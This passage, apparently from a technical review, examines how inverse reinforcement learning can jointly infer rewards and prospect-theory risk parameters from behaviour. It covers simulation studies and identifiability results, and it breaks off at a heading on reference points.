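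The inverse method needs the gradient, and the proof for the gradient adds a tighter restriction. If the smallest reward is 1, the largest reward multiplied by α·d must stay below 1. With α = 0.7 and d = 0.9, no reward can exceed about 1.59, so the best possible step is worth at most about 1.59 times as much as a collision. This restriction seems stricter than necessary. V is already known when the gradient calculation starts, so each round should shrink the error by a factor close to α·d, whatever the largest reward is.

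### Adjusting the reward and γ at once

The observer starts with a guess at γ and the reward weights, solves for the policies at both depths, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of every recorded move. The maximum in the recursion gets in the way where two actions tie for best, so Tian and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (x₁^100 + … + xₙ^100)^(1/100)

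This approximation works only for positive values, which the condition on rewards already ensures. With five actions, it exceeds the true maximum by at most 1.6%.

Now write ∂ for the rate of change with respect to one parameter, v′ for the slope of v, and x for r(s,a,b) + d·V(s′). The action values change at the rate

∂Q(s,a) = Σ [ ∂ρ(b)·v(x) + ρ(b)·v′(x)·(∂r + d·∂V(s′)) ].

The first product covers changes in the decision weights, which depend on γ and on the partner's reward, which the agent uses to predict the partner's moves. The second product covers changes in the outcomes, which depend on the agent's own reward. ∂V is a weighted sum of the ∂Q values in which the best action has nearly all the weight, so the observer can solve the equation by repeated updating, as with V itself. Each recorded move thus affects the estimates of γ and the reward weights together, and the observer needs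 a variety of moves to tell which estimate was wrong.

Depth is a whole number, so it can't be learned by gradient ascent. Tian and colleagues treat it as a hidden trait, assign equal probability to each possible level at the start, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move. Suppose a level-1 agent would step forward with probability 0.8 and a level-2 agent with probability 0.4. One step forward raises the probability of level 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. The likelihood of the next move is the average of its probabilities at each level, weighted by the current probability of that level. The full method follows the gradient of this likelihood to a maximum, which may be only local.

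### What the simulated pairs showed

Tian and colleagues generated 100 pairs of trajectories from their own model, with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.7 for every agent and random starting positions and depths. They then used their method to estimate 25 reward weights for each agent, along with γ and the depths. They ran 25 trials and compared the learned rewards with those from a risk-neutral maximum entropy method. The Pearson correlation measures how linear the relationship between the learned and true rewards is, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order.

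| Correlation with the true rewards | Joint method | Risk-neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, agent 1 | 0.865 | 0.615 |
| Pearson, agent 2 | 0.893 | 0.462 |
| Spearman, agent 1 | 0.824 | 0.529 |
| Spearman, agent 2 | 0.763 | 0.471 |

The joint method did much better, though even the best linear fit to its rewards would leave unexplained about a quarter of the variation in agent 1's true rewards and a fifth in agent 2's. It identified the depth of reasoning correctly in 86% of cases for one agent and 92% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing between two levels.

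None of these numbers concerns γ. Tian and colleagues plot the average error of each parameter and conclude that the method recovers γ effectively, but they do not state the size of the error in the text.

γ was also the only CPT parameter that the method learned. α stayed fixed, apparently at its true value. With the reference point at zero and only gains on offer, λ, β and δ had no effect on anyone's behaviour. The experiment shows that an observer who already knows the rest of the model can learn a detailed reward together with the strength of probability weighting. It doesn't test whether loss aversion or the reference point can be learned in the same way.

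The improvement can't all be attributed to CPT either. The baseline learns each agent's reward separately and treats the partner's actual path as known in advance. It therefore omits limited reasoning as well as CPT, and knowing the partner's path removes the uncertainty that attitudes to risk would affect. The fairest comparison would have been the same game with α and γ both set to 1, but Tian and colleagues do not report it. The demonstrations also came from the fitted model, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for people who reason in some other way. Tian and colleagues named real driving data as their next step, and a follow-up, *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021), applied joint inference of rewards and reasoning depth to such data.

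### Comparing gambles instead of watching behaviour

Tung and colleagues avoid multi-step planning by asking a simulated user which of two robot actions is better. The robot moves among pedestrians and has seven actions, such as stopping or turning left. For each action in each scene, they simulate 50 outcomes and record five features: the closest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, progress towards the goal, the smoothness of the path and the number of collisions. The reward of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features. The user's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, with each action's CPT value in place of Q.

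The learner fits the reward weights and the CPT parameters together by maximum likelihood. Tung and colleagues don't list the CPT parameters it fits, but they define their simulated users by five: α, β, λ, γ and δ. If the learner fits the same five, it has ten unknowns including the five reward weights, not counting the reference point and the choice precision.

Comparisons of this kind remove much of the computation that makes the joint problem hard. Each option is a complete gamble, so the observer can calculate its CPT value directly for any candidate parameters, without solving for a policy or deciding whether the expert judges whole returns or single steps. A comparison can also include options that the user would never choose, whereas a demonstration shows only what the expert did.

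The observer can also vary the probability of a loss. For a user with λ = 2.25 and δ = 0.69, ignoring curvature, a 2% risk of a loss weighs about 8.7 times as much as its expected value under Tung and colleagues' probability weighting function, and a 50% risk about 2.1 times as much. If every demonstration involved the 2% risk, a risk-neutral expert who cared 8.7 times as much about the loss would behave the same way. Asking about both risks separates the two explanations, because no single penalty for the loss fits both answers.

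When the simulated users followed CPT, the joint learner did substantially better than one that assumed expected utility, and it kept improving with more comparisons. The expected-utility learner did better when the users followed expected utility, because the joint learner's extra CPT parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues measured success by regret, the value a user would lose by accepting the learned model's choice of action in a new scene, averaged over five random seeds.

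Tung and colleagues suggest from these curves that the joint learner can separate reward weights from sensitivity to risk. Regret is weak evidence for this, because a model has zero regret if it ranks the right action first out of seven, and many combinations of weights and risk parameters could do that. They chose the true values, so they could have run a parameter recovery test, but they don't report how close the fitted values came.

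The set-up also limits what the users' choices can reveal about rare disasters, because with 50 equally weighted outcomes the chance of a collision is either zero or at least 2%. The users labelled with Tversky and Kahneman's values also don't weight probabilities quite as the median student did in the 1992 study, because Tung and colleagues put the exponents into a different weighting formula. Their formula gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of 0.077, while the original gives it 0.062.

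The simulated users know the exact distribution of outcomes for every action. A real person would have to learn it by reading the odds or watching a set of clips, and the format may matter because of the description–experience gap. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Choosing the questions

An observer who controls the odds can also work out which odds would reveal the most. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) studies this for an expert with a simpler attitude to risk. The expert minimises cost and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but has no reference point or loss aversion. The observer doesn't know the expert's cost for each outcome or how much extra weight the worst outcomes get.

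For example, suppose three outcomes have costs of 0, c and 1. One expert might judge an option by its average cost in the worst half of cases, and another by its average cost in the worst fifth. Two questions are enough to distinguish the following three experts.

| Expert | A 40% chance of c, or a 15% chance of 1? | c for certain, or a 12% chance of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5, looks at the worst half | 15% chance of 1 | 12% chance of 1 |
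| c = 0.3, looks at the worst half | 40% chance of c | 12% chance of 1 |
| c = 0.5, looks at the worst fifth | 40% chance of c | c for certain |

An expert who finds the middle outcome less costly and one who worries more about the worst cases could give the same answer to the first question. The second question can tell them apart because it changes the odds but not the costs.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a question of this kind exists for any two different experts on a finite list, as long as there are at least three different costs and some technical conditions hold. With only two costs, everyone, including an error-free CPT expert, picks the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, so the answers reveal nothing about attitudes to risk. Cheng and colleagues also extend the proof to an expert who plans over many steps with a nested recursion and whose discount factor is unknown.

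In the simulations, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right expert among 36 candidates, and well-chosen questions took far fewer. In principle, six error-free answers could be enough. The reward part of the problem was easy, though, because the observer already knew that the three costs were 0, 0.5 and 1 and only had to choose among three ways of assigning them to the outcomes. The simulated expert also never made a mistake. When the true expert was not among the candidates, the method with chosen questions settled on the closest candidate and treated it as the true expert.

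Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the expert to make mistakes but do not learn the reward. The expert chooses between two investments whose possible losses are stated, so the observer has to learn only how the expert distorts probabilities. They prove that the observer's belief in the correct candidate distortion approaches certainty exponentially fast if the expert's probability of picking the preferred option exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

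According to Liu and colleagues, the error in Cheng and colleagues' method falls only with roughly the square root of the number of questions, because that method identifies more components. This suggests that learning the reward as well slows learning, but the two rates come from separate proofs, not from a test on the same data. The exponential guarantee is also loose. With ten candidates, 95% confidence and an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, the bound is uninformative below about 1.5 million questions, even if the observer picks the pair of candidates to compare at random every time, though the method may need far fewer.

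The method in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns the reward but takes the attitude to risk as a fixed input. It estimates a probability distribution for the reward of each action in each state. In most of the main experiments, the attitude to risk is set so that only the worst 5% of returns count.

### Untangling a product

Some years earlier, Singh and colleagues developed a way to learn both cost weights and an attitude to risk from demonstrations. Their expert doesn't know the true odds and acts as if the worst distribution in a set of possible distributions were true. The observer knows neither this set nor the weights ω on the cost features. The set and the weights are hard to separate because behaviour depends on the products q(j)·ω(h), where q(j) is the probability the expert gives disturbance j and ω(h) is the weight on feature h.

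Singh and colleagues treat each product as a separate unknown, which turns the problem into a linear one that a computer can solve quickly. The probabilities add up to 1, and the observer can scale the weights to do the same, so the totals of the products give back both. Here is an example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total = probability |
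|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Disturbance 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Total = weight | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The linear problem also has solutions that are not products of weights and probabilities. For example, a table with 0 and 0.20 in the first row and 0.70 and 0.10 in the second has the same totals, but no weights and probabilities multiply to give those entries. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest checking how close each solution is to a table of products and whether the different solutions agree on the weights. An observer can run both checks without knowing the true answer, so they are useful for data from real people.

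In a simulation with three features and three disturbances, the weights estimated from 200 demonstrations clustered near the true ones. When the cost function was known, about 20 demonstrations were enough to recover the expert's attitude to risk closely. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but learning both would be expected to take more demonstrations. Each demonstration was unusually informative because the expert set five continuous controls without error. A person who chooses between two options, and sometimes makes mistakes, provides much less information per decision.

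Singh and colleagues also developed a multi-step method that learns both the cost and the attitude to risk by maximum likelihood, and tested their approach on ten people in a driving simulator. The participants had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially when there was a danger of collision. The drivers' true cost weights are unknown, so the predictions can't confirm that the method separated cost from risk attitude correctly. The model also has no reference point, so the study provides no evidence on whether λ can be learned along with the reward.

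## Which parameters can behaviour reveal in principle?

The studies of joint learning used limited data, and most fixed some of the risk parameters in advance. But even an observer who could watch the same expert indefinitely, in any situation the observer chose to set up, could not determine some parameters. Which ones depends mainly on whether the observer knows the reward.

### When the observer knows the outcomes

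Behaviour reveals the most about prospect theory's parameters when the expert chooses between gambles with known outcomes. In *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Wakker and Tversky (1993) studied an expert who ranks every possible gamble on a finite set of events, such as the faces of a die. The outcomes can be money or anything else that varies continuously, and the status quo is fixed. They proved that if the rankings fit CPT, each event has a unique decision weight for gains and another for losses, given the order of the gamble's outcomes across events. The subjective value function v is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. If the observer also knows the probabilities of the events, the weights trace out w⁺ and w⁻.

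The free constant is harmless because it doesn't change α, β or λ. In expected utility theory, the observer can also add the same number to the utility of every outcome. CPT doesn't allow this because v must be zero at the status quo, where the expert switches from one weighting function to the other.

The theorem also gives conditions under which CPT holds. The expert must rank all gambles without cycles, and small changes in outcomes must not cause jumps in preference. Two gambles with equally good gains and equally bad losses must be equally good overall. Finally, certain comparisons of value differences must never contradict each other, a condition called trade-off consistency.

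The uniqueness result also needs gambles that mix gains with losses. Without them, multiplying the loss half of v by any positive number would leave every ranking unchanged, so behaviour could not reveal λ. The yellow-light study had this problem, since both the ticket and the late fee were losses. Even with mixed gambles the comparison is indirect, because gains and losses have different weights. Wakker and Tversky solve this with two gambles. In the first, the gains alone are as good as a sure gain of x and the losses alone are as bad as a sure loss of x. The second does the same for a smaller amount y. The CPT values of the two gambles are then v(x) + v(−x) and v(y) + v(−y), and a loss-averse expert never prefers the first.

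### Measuring felt value when the weights are unknown

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding v. Asking someone which sure amount is as good as a gamble doesn't isolate v, because the answer also depends on w. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the trade-off method, which removes w from the calculation.

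The observer picks an event with probability p, two small prizes R and r, with R larger than r, and a starting prize a₀ that is larger than both. The observer then raises a₁ until the expert is indifferent between these two gambles:

a₁ if the event happens, otherwise r

a₀ if the event happens, otherwise R

Next, the observer puts a₁ in place of a₀ and finds the a₂ that restores indifference. Write π for the decision weight of the event and π′ for the weight of its not happening. Both are the same in all four gambles, so CPT implies

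π·[v(a₁) − v(a₀)] = π′·[v(R) − v(r)] = π·[v(a₂) − v(a₁)].

Dividing by π shows that the steps from a₀ to a₁ and from a₁ to a₂ are equally large in felt value. The observer doesn't need to know π or even p.

With an even chance, R = 50, r = 0 and a₀ = 100, an expert with the 1992 median parameters gives a₁ of about 189 and a₂ of about 283. Without probability distortion, the same expert would give about 164 and 231. Both series are evenly spaced in felt value for α = 0.88, so the observer finds the right curvature whether or not the expert distorts probabilities. Once the observer knows v for gains, one more question is enough to find a weight. If the expert is indifferent between $73.70 for sure and a 0.8 chance of $130, then w⁺(0.8) = v(73.7)/v(130), or about 0.61.

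The prizes must keep their order, which is why a₀ has to start above R. Wakker and Tversky give an example with a biased coin. Someone prefers 11 dollars on heads and 20 on tails to 10 on heads and 21 on tails, but 30 and 21 to 31 and 20. We can't infer anything certain about v from these two choices. The person may value an extra dollar more at 10 than at 30, but the weight of tails may also have changed, because tails brings the better prize in the first pair of gambles and the worse prize in the second.

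Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on hypothetical choices about money and, with 54 people, about years of life. People were more averse to risk with years of life, but the curvature measured with the trade-off method was similar for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility. An observer who asked only for sure amounts would have missed this distinction. The trade-off questions always came before the older methods, so the order may explain part of the difference between methods. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, later extended the approach to measure loss aversion without assuming a formula for v.

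### An unknown reward in a single choice

An unknown reward function adds a step to the model. The expert turns the outcome x into a reward r(x) and then assigns that reward the value v(r(x)). Because the uniqueness theorem allows outcomes of any kind, it applies to the combined function, but it gives no way to separate v from r.

Suppose two experts have the same probability weighting w, but one has the reward r(x) = x and curvature α = 0.5, while the other has r(x) = √x and α = 1. Both value a gain of x at √x, so they make the same choice between any two gambles over gains, or choose with the same probabilities if both make softmax errors with the same η. Any increasing change to the reward that keeps zero fixed also leaves choices the same, provided that the value function v changes to undo it. These changes don't affect w, because it acts on probabilities.

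A reward built from known features avoids the problem. If the reward is proportional to speed, for example, any curvature in the combined function must come from v. The accuracy of the estimate of α then depends on the choice of feature. A modeller who used the square root of speed instead would estimate an α twice as large from the same expert behaviour.

The surprise-driven expert is different, because v acts on the gap between a reward and the expected reward. With exponents of 0.5, no loss aversion and r(x) = x, an expert values an even chance of 16 or 0 as much as 8 for sure. With exponents of 1 and r(x) = √x, an expert values the same gamble as much as 4 for sure, so even a single choice can distinguish the two. Some pairs of this kind still make the same choices, such as an expert with an exponential v applied to one reward and an expert with a linear v applied to an exponential transformation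 of that reward.

### Rewards that add up over time

A task with several steps can separate reward from the curvature of v, because an expert who judges the whole return adds up the rewards before applying v. Suppose the two experts choose between 16 followed by 0 and 9 followed by 4, with no discounting and no risk.

| Expert | 16, then 0 | 9, then 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) = x, α = 0.5 | √(16 + 0) = 4 | √(9 + 4) = 3.6 | 16, then 0 |
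| r(x) = √x, α = 1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 9, then 4 |

Sure sequences work in general. Because v is increasing, it cannot change which total is larger, so the expert's choices between sure sequences depend only on sums of rewards. Suppose the observer adjusts b until the expert is indifferent between 16 followed by 0 and 9 followed by b. Then r(16) − r(9) = r(b) − r(0), which gives b = 7 for the first expert and b = 1 for the second. Enough questions like this determine r up to its unit and an added constant, and comparing early with late payments gives the discount factor. The observer can then treat r as known and learn v from gambles.

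When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward acts like shifting the reference point x₀, so the observer must fix either the constant or x₀ before estimating the other.

A nested expert, who applies v at every step, ranks the two sequences as in the table, but the unit of reward now matters more. Suppose α and β are equal and x₀ = 0. Multiplying all rewards by c leaves the expert's choices unchanged if the discount factor d is also multiplied by c^(1−α) and η is divided by c^α. With α = 0.88, for example, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the ranking of plans as lowering the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.90. An observer therefore needs to fix the unit of reward before estimating d, since fixing d instead involves an assumption about the unit.

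### Loss aversion and the weight of a crash

If a crash is a driver's only possible loss and has reward −ω, the driver feels it as −λ·ω^β. The parameters λ, β and ω affect the driver's choices only through this product. A driver with λ = 2.25, β = 0.88 and a crash weight of 10 therefore behaves exactly like one with the same β, no loss aversion (λ = 1) and a crash weight of about 25. Changing the chance of a crash doesn't separate the parameters, because the probability weight multiplies the same product every time.

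To separate λ from the crash weight, the observer needs the same feature on both sides of the reference point. Suppose the driver can earn a bonus of 30 by accepting a guaranteed minor collision, such as one that dents the bumper, and otherwise gets 10. The total return after the collision is 20 for the first driver and about 5 for the second. Both totals are gains, so λ has no effect, and only the first driver accepts. The observer can infer the crash weight from this choice, and then λ from the risky choices. The observer could also use a feature that can be either a gain or a loss, such as minutes saved or lost.

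For the surprise-driven expert, varying the probability of a crash is enough to separate λ from ω. This expert feels relief when no crash happens, so the effect of λ on the balance between relief and disappointment depends on that probability. When the crash is certain, there is no surprise, and the expert's valuation is −ω.

### The unit of reward

Loss aversion has a second problem when α and β differ, because its size then depends on the unit. Multiplying every reward by c and keeping the behaviour the same requires a new value of λ:

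λ′ = λ·c^(α−β)

In the second grid experiment by Ratliff and Mazumdar, the expert had α = 0.7, β = 0.9 and λ = 2. If those rewards were dollars, the same preferences expressed in cents would have λ = 0.80. The change of unit alone would turn apparent loss aversion into its opposite. Money has a customary unit, but a reward built from speed, comfort and distance does not, so an estimate of λ from IRL means little unless the modeller states the scale or sets α equal to β.

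Wakker and Tversky define loss aversion without choosing a unit, by requiring v to be steeper at every loss than at the gain of the same size. A power function with unequal exponents can't satisfy this for any λ. If β is larger than α, gains are steeper close to the reference point, and if β is smaller, gains are steeper far from it.

A change in the reward unit can also be offset by a change in the choice precision η. If α and β are equal, multiplying all rewards by c multiplies every CPT value by c^α, and dividing η by c^α restores the original choice probabilities. No experiment on the expert's choices can therefore distinguish someone who cares a great deal about the outcomes but chooses carelessly from someone who cares less and chooses carefully. The observer has to fix η or one of the reward weights, and should say which. Fixing both adds an assumption about the expert, and if it is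 wrong, the estimate of α may shift to compensate, as may have happened in the roundabout study.

### Distorted probabilities and mistaken beliefs

An expert who gives a weight of 0.19 to an event with a true probability of 0.1 may know the odds and distort them, as the 1992 formula describes, or may believe the probability is 0.19 and use it without distortion. Bets on this event alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. Wakker and Tversky's theorem covers events whose probabilities may be unknown, so the unique weights it establishes may combine distortion and belief. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) developed a way to measure weighting functions without assuming a formula, and they describe these functions as capturing attitudes to risk, subjective beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) together.

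Observing choices about more events helps to distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs, because the probabilities an expert assigns to an event and its opposite must add up to 1. If the expert believes that an event has a probability of 0.19, its opposite must have a probability of 0.81. Under the 1992 formula for gains, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 get weights of 0.19 and 0.71, which add up to 0.90, a total that mistaken beliefs alone can't produce.

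The observer can also measure beliefs directly by offering two bets with the same prize. One pays 100 dollars if another car yields, and the other pays 100 dollars if a spinner stops in a marked sector. The observer adjusts the sector until the expert is indifferent between the bets, which means that the two events have equal weights. Since w is increasing, equal weights imply equal probabilities, whatever its exact shape. If the sector covers 74% of the spinner, the expert believes that the car has a 74% chance of yielding. This assumes that the expert treats stated and unstated odds in the same way. An expert who dislikes ambiguity would be indifferent at a smaller sector, so the observer would underestimate the belief.

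Ordinary demonstrations contain no such bets. Rawat and Rust describe IRL as inferring preferences from people who act on their beliefs about how actions affect outcomes. In practice the modeller usually supplies those beliefs as transition probabilities. If the expert's beliefs are different, the error distorts the estimated reward or the estimated w.

### Adding a potential to the reward

One family of reward changes is invisible in ordinary IRL. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

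d·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping, and designers use it to guide a learning agent towards its goal, because it does not alter the best policy of a risk-neutral agent. Its effect on a prospect-theory expert depends on where v acts.

Take first an expert who judges the whole return. Over an episode that visits states s₀ to s_T, the added terms cancel in pairs:

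[d·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + d·[d·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = d^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless task with d below 1 and a bounded potential. The new return is G′ = G − Φ(s₀), and its distance from the reference point is

G′ − x₀ = G − (x₀ + Φ(s₀)).

Shaping the reward therefore changes every gain and loss exactly as moving the reference point from x₀ to x₀ + Φ(s₀) would. The probabilities and the order of the outcomes don't change, so each policy has the same CPT value in both cases.

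This can reverse a choice. With x₀ = 0 and the 1992 median parameters, an expert in the cup-stacking task prefers the unstable tower, which has a CPT value of 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one. If the starting state is given a potential of 20, the stable tower brings a return of 0, and the unstable one brings a gain of 85 with probability 0.2 or a loss of 20 with probability 0.8. The unstable tower's CPT value is then about −8, so the expert builds the stable one. A designer who shaped the reward this way to speed up learning would therefore change which tower this agent prefers. An observer could also explain the choice that most participants made by supposing that their reference point was 20 points.

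If Φ(s₀) is zero, shaping has no effect on this expert, so infinitely many rewards remain possible even when the observer knows x₀. Watching the expert from several starting states that share the same x₀ rules out some of these rewards, because the potential must then be zero at each start. Other shifts would go undetected only for special forms of v, since Wakker and Tversky prove that adding a constant to every outcome leaves all preferences among gains unchanged only if v is linear or exponential.

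For a surprise-driven expert, the potential cancels completely. Let Q solve the original problem and try Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) with the shaped reward. The new surprise is

y′ = r + d·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + d·[max Q(s′,b) − Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) − Φ(s)]

= r + d·max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) = y.

All the surprises are unchanged, so their average felt value is too, and Q′ is the solution for the shaped reward. Within any state, Q′ differs from Q by the same amount for every action, so softmax choices don't change. This result doesn't depend on the starting potential, x₀, λ or the exponents.

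The nested expert belongs to neither group. Subtracting Φ(s) inside v has the same effect as subtracting it outside only if v is a straight line, so shaping generally changes that expert's behaviour at every step.

### A free reward can hide any attitude to risk

Shaping changes the reward but not the expert's risk parameters. A more serious problem arises if the observer allows r(s,a) to be any number for each state and action, because a surprise-driven expert's behaviour in a single environment is then compatible with every value of λ, α and β.

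The proof is short. Choose any values for the risk parameters. The recorded choice probabilities determine only the differences between action values within a state,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/η)·log[ P(a|s) / P(b|s) ],

so take any Q with these differences. For each state and action, look for a reward r(s,a) that makes the average felt surprise zero. Raising this reward raises every possible surprise, so the average climbs continuously from far below zero to far above it and crosses zero exactly once. That crossing point is the required reward. The resulting expert has the chosen risk parameters and behaves exactly as recorded. The argument also works for a nested expert, with the CPT value in place of the average felt surprise, and it then covers γ and δ as well.

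The well-known ambiguity of the reward therefore extends to the risk parameters. Unlimited data from one environment would not remove it, because the proof already assumes that the exact choice probabilities are known.

Changing the odds can help identify parameters. Suppose a driver can wait, which is worth 0, or go. Going has its own reward and leads to a state worth −10 with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a state worth 0. There is no discounting, and both exponents and η equal 1.

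| Driver | Goes when the risk is 5% | Goes when the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| reward for going 1.00, λ = 1 | 62% | 27% |
| reward for going 1.56, λ = 2.25 | 62% | 12% |

The second driver's greater eagerness completely hides the loss aversion at the lower risk, but not at the higher risk if the reward for going has stayed the same. Several environments are so useful because the observer sees new behaviour but has to explain it with the same rewards. Limiting the reward to a few features can have a similar effect within one environment, but then the conclusion depends on having the right features.

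### Learning a utility function from several environments

Lazzati and Metelli worked out how much an expert's behaviour in several environments can reveal about its utility function U when the observer knows the reward. The expert maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the total return and U is increasing and continuous. Requiring U(0) = 0 and U(Gmax) = Gmax, where Gmax is the largest possible return, fixes the scale of U. The model has no reference point or probability weighting, and the expert makes no errors.

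The expert may take the running total into account. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to do so when choosing between 50 euros for sure and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. Someone who has already earned 1,000 euros is more likely to gamble than someone who has earned nothing.

One environment leaves U largely open. In their first example, action A brings a return of 2, 1.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and action B brings 1.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An expert who chooses A reveals only that

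U(1.5) ≤ (2/3)·[1 + U(1)].

This condition rules out a risk-neutral expert, for whom the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.33. It allows both U(1) = 0.5 with U(1.5) = 1 and U(1) = 1.2 with U(1.5) = 1.4, which represent very different attitudes to risk.

The difference matters as soon as the odds change. In a second example, one action gives returns of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 with equal probability, and the other gives 0.25 or 0.75. The expert chooses the first action. Both utility functions below explain this choice.

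| | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Value of the first action | Value of the new second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Second utility | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The new second action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Of the two experts, only the one with the first utility function switches to it. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that imitation can fail in the original environment. A policy that is nearly perfect under one compatible utility function can fall short by at least 1 under another, on a scale from 0 to 2.

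They then prove that only one utility function U fits the expert's behaviour if the observer sees every optimal deterministic policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. The result requires a task with at least three states, two actions and two steps. In the proof, the expert chooses between a sure return and a gamble that gives either a higher or a lower return. Each probability q of the higher return that makes the two options equally good gives an equation for U.

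There is one obstacle, which is that no single gamble can range from 0 to the highest possible return H. Both results of the gamble follow the same first action, so they share its reward. Lazzati and Metelli get round this with three overlapping gambles:

U(1.5) = q₁·H + (1 − q₁)·U(1)

U(1) = q₂·U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)·U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃·U(1)

The observer reads off the three values of q and solves for the three utilities. For a risk-neutral expert with H = 2, each q is one half and U(1) is 1. Once U(1) is known, the observer can find the utility of any other return from one more gamble.

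This proof establishes identifiability under generous conditions, since it uses a continuous range of environments and an expert who never errs. It also assumes that the expert does not distort probabilities. Suppose that v is linear but the expert distorts probabilities with γ = 0.61. The expert then values a sure half point as much as a 65% chance of a full point. The observer would conclude that half a point has 65% of the utility of a full one, and so would wrongly infer a curved utility function. Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method to avoid this error, and its paired gambles would be a natural replacement for the single gambles in the proof.

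### Fifteen people and a ladder

Lazzati and Metelli also gave 15 members of their laboratory a hypothetical five-step task. It has four levels, and the player starts at the second. Staying put pays 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level. A greedy action pays double, but above the lowest level it carries a one-in-five risk of dropping down a level. A third action pays nothing, but below the top level it has a one-in-three chance of moving the player up a level. Participants knew all of this and said what they would do at various levels, steps and running totals.

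Ten of the 15 participants changed their action depending on how much they had already earned. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for their model, since the earlier IRL models let the expert respond only to the current state. Prospect theory predicts the same behaviour for an expert who judges the whole return, so the result doesn't favour a utility function over v and w. It does count against nested and surprise-driven experts whose state leaves out the running total. Some of the changes may have been inconsistency, which the model doesn't allow for, and the participants were researchers answering hypothetical questions.

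Lazzati and Metelli use an algorithm called TRACTOR-UL to find a utility function that fits the expert's behaviour. It starts from a guess, computes how an expert with that utility function would behave, and compares the resulting distribution of returns with the real one. It then raises the utility of returns that the real expert gets more often than predicted and lowers the utility of those the expert gets less often. On the participants' answers, it converged fastest when these adjustments were very large. Lazzati and Metelli think this is partly because many utility functions fit behaviour in a single environment, so a large adjustment is likely to land on one of them. In simulations with several environments, much smaller adjustments sometimes worked best. The experiment with participants can't show whether the fitted utility functions were correct, because nobody knows the true ones.

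### Designs that separate the parameters

For an expert who judges the whole return, the earlier arguments suggest how to solve the joint problem with unlimited data. The observer first learns the reward from sure sequences, then learns v on each side of the reference point from trade-off gambles. Gambles at many different odds then reveal w, and mixed gambles finally connect gains with losses. The order matters because each stage uses only quantities learned in earlier stages. The table lists what is needed to resolve each confusion.

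| Parameters that behaviour can confuse | What separates them |
|---|---|
| shape of the reward and curvature | sure sequences whose rewards add up, or a reward that is linear in known features |
| crash weight and λ | an outcome that includes a crash but is still a gain, or another feature that can be a gain or a loss |
| unit of reward and λ, if α and β differ | a stated unit, or the assumption that α = β |
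| unit of reward and η | nothing; the observer must fix one of them |
| probability weighting and belief | bets on different events for the same prize |
| starting potential and x₀ | nothing, for one starting state; the observer must fix one of them |
| unrestricted reward and any attitude to risk | the same reward under different transition probabilities |

Some of these entries are conventions and do no harm beyond making results less clear, except in parameter recovery tests. A learner that fits α and β separately and leaves the scale of the reward free could reproduce a simulated expert's behaviour perfectly and still return a different λ. The tester therefore has to put the expert's and the learner's parameters on the same scale before comparing them.

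The other entries require particular kinds of data. The comparisons that Tung and colleagues gave their simulated users come fairly close to providing such data, because each option is a gamble over known features, several of which can be unwelcome. Their learner can therefore observe losses that don't involve a collision, which gives it some chance of separating λ from the collision weight.

Recordings of ordinary behaviour are less suitable. Drivers rarely choose between risk-free sequences, and they almost never accept a guaranteed collision in return for a bonus. They face the same kind of gap in traffic at different speeds and distances, so the odds vary somewhat. But the observer usually has to guess both the odds and the driver's beliefs about them.

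## Can the reference point be found from behaviour?

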